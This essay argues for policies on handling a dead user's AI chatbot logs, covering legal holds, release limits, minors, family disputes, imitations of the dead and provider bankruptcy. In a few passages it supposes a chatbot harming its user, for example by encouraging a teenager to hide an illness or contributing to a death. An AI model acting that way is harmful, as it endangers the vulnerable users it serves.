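The main objection to a hold is that it keeps what the user tried to erase. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about the 2025 court order that forced OpenAI to retain the deleted chats of millions of people. But it accepted that suitably narrow orders to preserve evidence are common, and a hold on one dead person's account is narrow. The provider could still respect the deletion by keeping deleted chats sealed from relatives and producing them only to a court or coroner.

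False reports of death are a smaller problem. Someone could report a living user dead, which would stop that user's deletions from taking effect. The user should be able to end this hold, but only after a stricter check than a password, since a relative may have the user's phone.

A year would be a sensible retention period, with extensions while a lawsuit or inquest continues. If the user had chosen deletion at death, the provider should still wait a few months before deleting the conversations. This slightly delays what the user wanted, but immediate deletion would destroy any evidence in the conversations that the chatbot had harmed them.

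### How much to release

Releasing every conversation is the simplest policy, and it gives the family no reason to suspect that the provider left out the damaging parts. But an executor who is only looking for a bank account would also receive everything the user told the chatbot about their marriage.

Restricting access to a date range limits how much of the user's conversations the next of kin can see. The range should cover months rather than the last few days, and the user might have set it in advance, for example by excluding everything before a certain year.

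The provider could also send the representative a list of conversations, with dates and broad subjects instead of titles, and let them choose from it. But a family that suspected the provider of wrongdoing would have little reason to trust its software to label the conversations accurately.

In supervised reading, an independent person reads the log and reports on it, or sits with the family while they read. The Brazilian court approved a similar procedure. After a suicide, the independent person could be a clinician who helps the parents understand what they find. The method would be excessive for an executor who only wants a receipt.

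The purpose of a request should determine what the provider releases. An executor settling debts could get search results for financial records, and someone trying to understand a death could get conversations from a range of months. Anyone the user named should get whatever the user chose to share with them. Every release should include the dates when the model changed, so that readers do not mistake a software update for a change in the person.

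### People named in the chats

Redaction does little to protect people mentioned in the conversations from the user's family. If OpenAI blacked out the name of a dead man's former girlfriend, his sister would still know who she was. Redaction works better when the readers are researchers or people using court files, who never met her. For relatives, a signed promise not to publish passages about living people is a more useful safeguard, though the provider would rarely learn of a breach and might not sue.

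The most serious risk is to someone the user was afraid to name aloud, or to children still living with the requester. A provider could have a model check whether the log describes the requester as violent and send only those cases to a judge, but a husband would then learn from the referral that his wife had written about him. If every separated spouse's request went to a judge, the referral would reveal nothing about the log.

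Flanagan and colleagues propose that lawmakers forbid any automatic authority based only on kinship. They want delegated access to leave an audit trail. They also propose a right to audit who has used one's digital identity after death, though someone else would have to exercise it. They concede that relatives in many societies expect access by default, so a provider with users in a hundred countries will offend some families whichever rule it picks.

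### Minors, and relatives who disagree

In most US states, people under 18 cannot make a will, so a provider's setting may be the only formal way for a 16-year-old to say who should read their chats after they die. Providers should offer teenagers this setting and let them name an adult other than a parent. If a teenager made no choice, the case for giving the parents access is stronger than it would be for an adult user's next of kin, because parents are legally responsible for a child and will usually be the ones investigating the death.

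When relatives disagree, the provider should be slowest to delete the conversations, because deletion cannot be undone. It should act on a deletion request only after the other close relatives have been notified or the personal representative has confirmed the request in writing. Flanagan and colleagues suggest giving authority to several people jointly, which for deletion could mean requiring two signatures. This would give any one relative a veto over deletion, but not over other requests.

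The provider should not try to decide which relative loved the user more. It has no way to find out, and support staff would end up favouring whichever relative contacted them most often.

### When the provider may be at fault

EFF argues that AI companies should insist on a warrant before giving chat logs to the police, and should publish how many requests governments make. This is sound for living users, because the company is protecting people who often do not know about the request.

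When a chatbot may have played a part in a user's death, resisting the family's request for the conversations also protects the company. Its lawyers decide whether to cite the user's privacy, and they know what the log contains. Even if they act in good faith, the family has no reason to believe it.

A judge has the authority to decide instead but usually needs a lawsuit first. A regulator such as Ofcom can act without one, but few countries have given a regulator that power. An arbitrator paid by the companies would be quicker, but families would distrust the arrangement. The best choice is probably a neutral lawyer whom a court appoints and the company pays. The lawyer would read the log and decide what each side receives. American courts already appoint such people, often called special masters, to sort disputed evidence.

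A provider can also limit its own discretion without waiting for a court. It could promise not to oppose a request that the dead user's personal representative supports, since the privacy is the user's and the representative speaks for the estate. It could also publish how many requests it refuses after a user's death, as EFF wants it to do for government requests.

The policy could also let outsiders check that nobody has altered the log. On the first day of the hold, the provider would compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, and send it to the family and the coroner. The code reveals nothing about the conversations. Years later, an expert could compute the hash of the file produced in court and compare the two codes. This would not detect deletions made before the first day, which is another reason to start the hold early.

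### Training and imitations

Once a provider learns that a user has died, it should stop training models on the user's log unless the user had agreed to continued use. Stopping future training is easy. Van Kempen and colleagues also propose that, within about 30 days of an heir's deletion request, the company remove the data and its influence on any model, and send a compliance report to the legacy contact. They did not test whether anyone can do this reliably. A provider should promise to delete the data, which it can do, and say that it may be unable to remove the data's influence from a model that has already been trained.

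Imitations of the dead raise a different problem. In July 2026 CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported that startups were building them from emails, photos and voice recordings. A chat log would be good material too, with thousands of messages in the person's own words. But it shows how the person wrote to a machine when they wanted something from it, so relatives might find the imitation oddly curt.

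Not everyone who has made such a bot regrets it. Flanagan and colleagues retell the story of Joshua, a Canadian who fed a chatbot the texts and emails of his girlfriend, Jessica, eight years after she died. The chatbot arguably helped him say goodbye. Ahmad, who built a bot of his late father, told Ars Technica that his father "would have been fine with it", but Ahmad regretted not having asked him.

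The law mostly doesn't restrict private bots that imitate the dead. According to *A Right to Be Left Dead*, New York's 2020 law on computer-generated likenesses protects people who regularly act, sing, dance or play an instrument. Louisiana's 2022 law covers anyone's identity for fifty years after death, but only against unauthorized commercial use. Neither law would stop a sister from pasting her dead brother's chats into a chatbot for her own use.

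*The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Haneman, 2025) suggests giving the dead a right to have their data deleted, rather than a right to control what others make from it. This is easier to enforce, because a provider knows what data it stores but not what people do with copies. But a brother could then prevent a chatbot imitation of the dead user only by erasing the log, and his sister would lose the record too.

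A provider could instead set a separate rule for imitation. It would never build or license an imitation from a user's chats unless the user had specifically agreed to it, and it would forbid other customers to do so on its service. It could not control how people used copies of the chats that it had already released. Van Kempen and colleagues would also ban the use of donated data for targeted advertising or political persuasion, and for cloned voices or images that misrepresent the dead or cause harm. They suggest that consent last for a fixed term, such as five or ten years, after which whoever uses the data must get a new agreement or delete it.

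### If the provider goes bankrupt

All these promises are worth little if a buyer can drop them, as the terms of the Character.AI sale showed. Putting them in writing in advance helps. Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal information to outsiders, a sale must either follow the policy or be approved by the court after it appoints a privacy ombudsman and holds a hearing.

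A provider's policy should state that it will transfer the logs of users it knows to have died only to a buyer that accepts the same rules on death. If no buyer does, the provider should give representatives and legacy contacts several months to collect what they are entitled to, and then delete the rest. They need this time because the dead users cannot respond to the email announcing the closing date.

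### Two defaults and three deaths

The default remains the hardest choice. Under a closed default, the provider keeps the log locked unless the user opted in or a court orders its release. Under an open default, the personal representative can read it unless the user opted out. In each of these three invented cases, the user never changed the settings and left no will.

| Who died | Closed: who can read the log | Open: who can read the log |
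|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old whose parents ask | Nobody, without a court order | The parents, once a court appoints one of them |
| A man of 45 who left his wife two years ago but never divorced | Nobody, without a court order | Probably his wife, who is usually first in line to administer the estate |
| A man of 30 who killed his father and then himself | Nobody, without a court order | His own representative, but not his father's |

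The closed default treats the 16-year-old badly. It counts her silence as a refusal, although she was probably too young to make a will and had no reason to think about dying. If the chatbot had encouraged her to hide an illness, her parents might need a claim to get the log, even if only the log could show them that they had one.

Giving parents a dead child's conversations by default works well for most families but very badly for a few. If a girl had told the chatbot that her father hit her, he could read it and perhaps work out which of her siblings had known. An independent reader who checked the log before release would catch many such cases. Each review would cost money, but requests would be few and the providers could afford it.

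The results are reversed for the estranged husband. Under the open default, his wife could read two years of complaints about her, his messages about a new partner, and his preparations for the divorce. If he had drafted questions for his lawyer, she might be able to waive the privilege that had protected them. He could have opted out, but a man who has put off his divorce is unlikely to have updated his chatbot settings.

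The closed default protects him, but it also denies access to his new partner, who may have been the person he would have chosen. His wife could still have the log destroyed by closing the account, unless the policy treated closing an account separately from deleting its contents.

Neither default works in the case of the man who killed his father. Under the open default, the outcome would depend on who became the son's representative. If it were his mother, she could read everything, which might seem fair because she is also the victim's widow. But if the court appointed a brother who had known about the threats and done nothing, he could read the log, keep it from the rest of the family and ask for its deletion. The father's representative would have no say, because the father wrote none of the log.

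Under the closed default, the provider may be a defendant and also the only party that can read the log. Suzanne Adams's estate was in a similar position, knowing the conversations only from her son's videos. A policy needs a separate rule for when a dead user is suspected of killing someone. It should require the provider to preserve the log for a long time, refuse all deletion requests, and send requests from the user's and the victim's families to a neutral lawyer. The user's privacy still matters, mainly in passages unrelated to the killing, which the lawyer can leave out.

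For other adults, the closed default seems better than the open one, as long as the provider keeps the log for a few years. A court can still open the log later, whereas disclosure to an estranged wife, for example, can't be undone. This argument is weaker for children, who should come under the open default with an independent reader.

Harbinja and the many families who would like to understand a death could fairly object that a closed default makes grieving people pay for a lawyer. The provider could answer much of this objection by funding an inexpensive review process. A representative would explain in one page what they wanted to know, and an independent reader, bound to secrecy, would look for the answer in the conversations. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the representative would have to consent to that reading first. The sister in the original example would still have to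 become administrator, or persuade whoever did to ask on her behalf, but she would not have to invent a debt or a lawsuit to justify asking.
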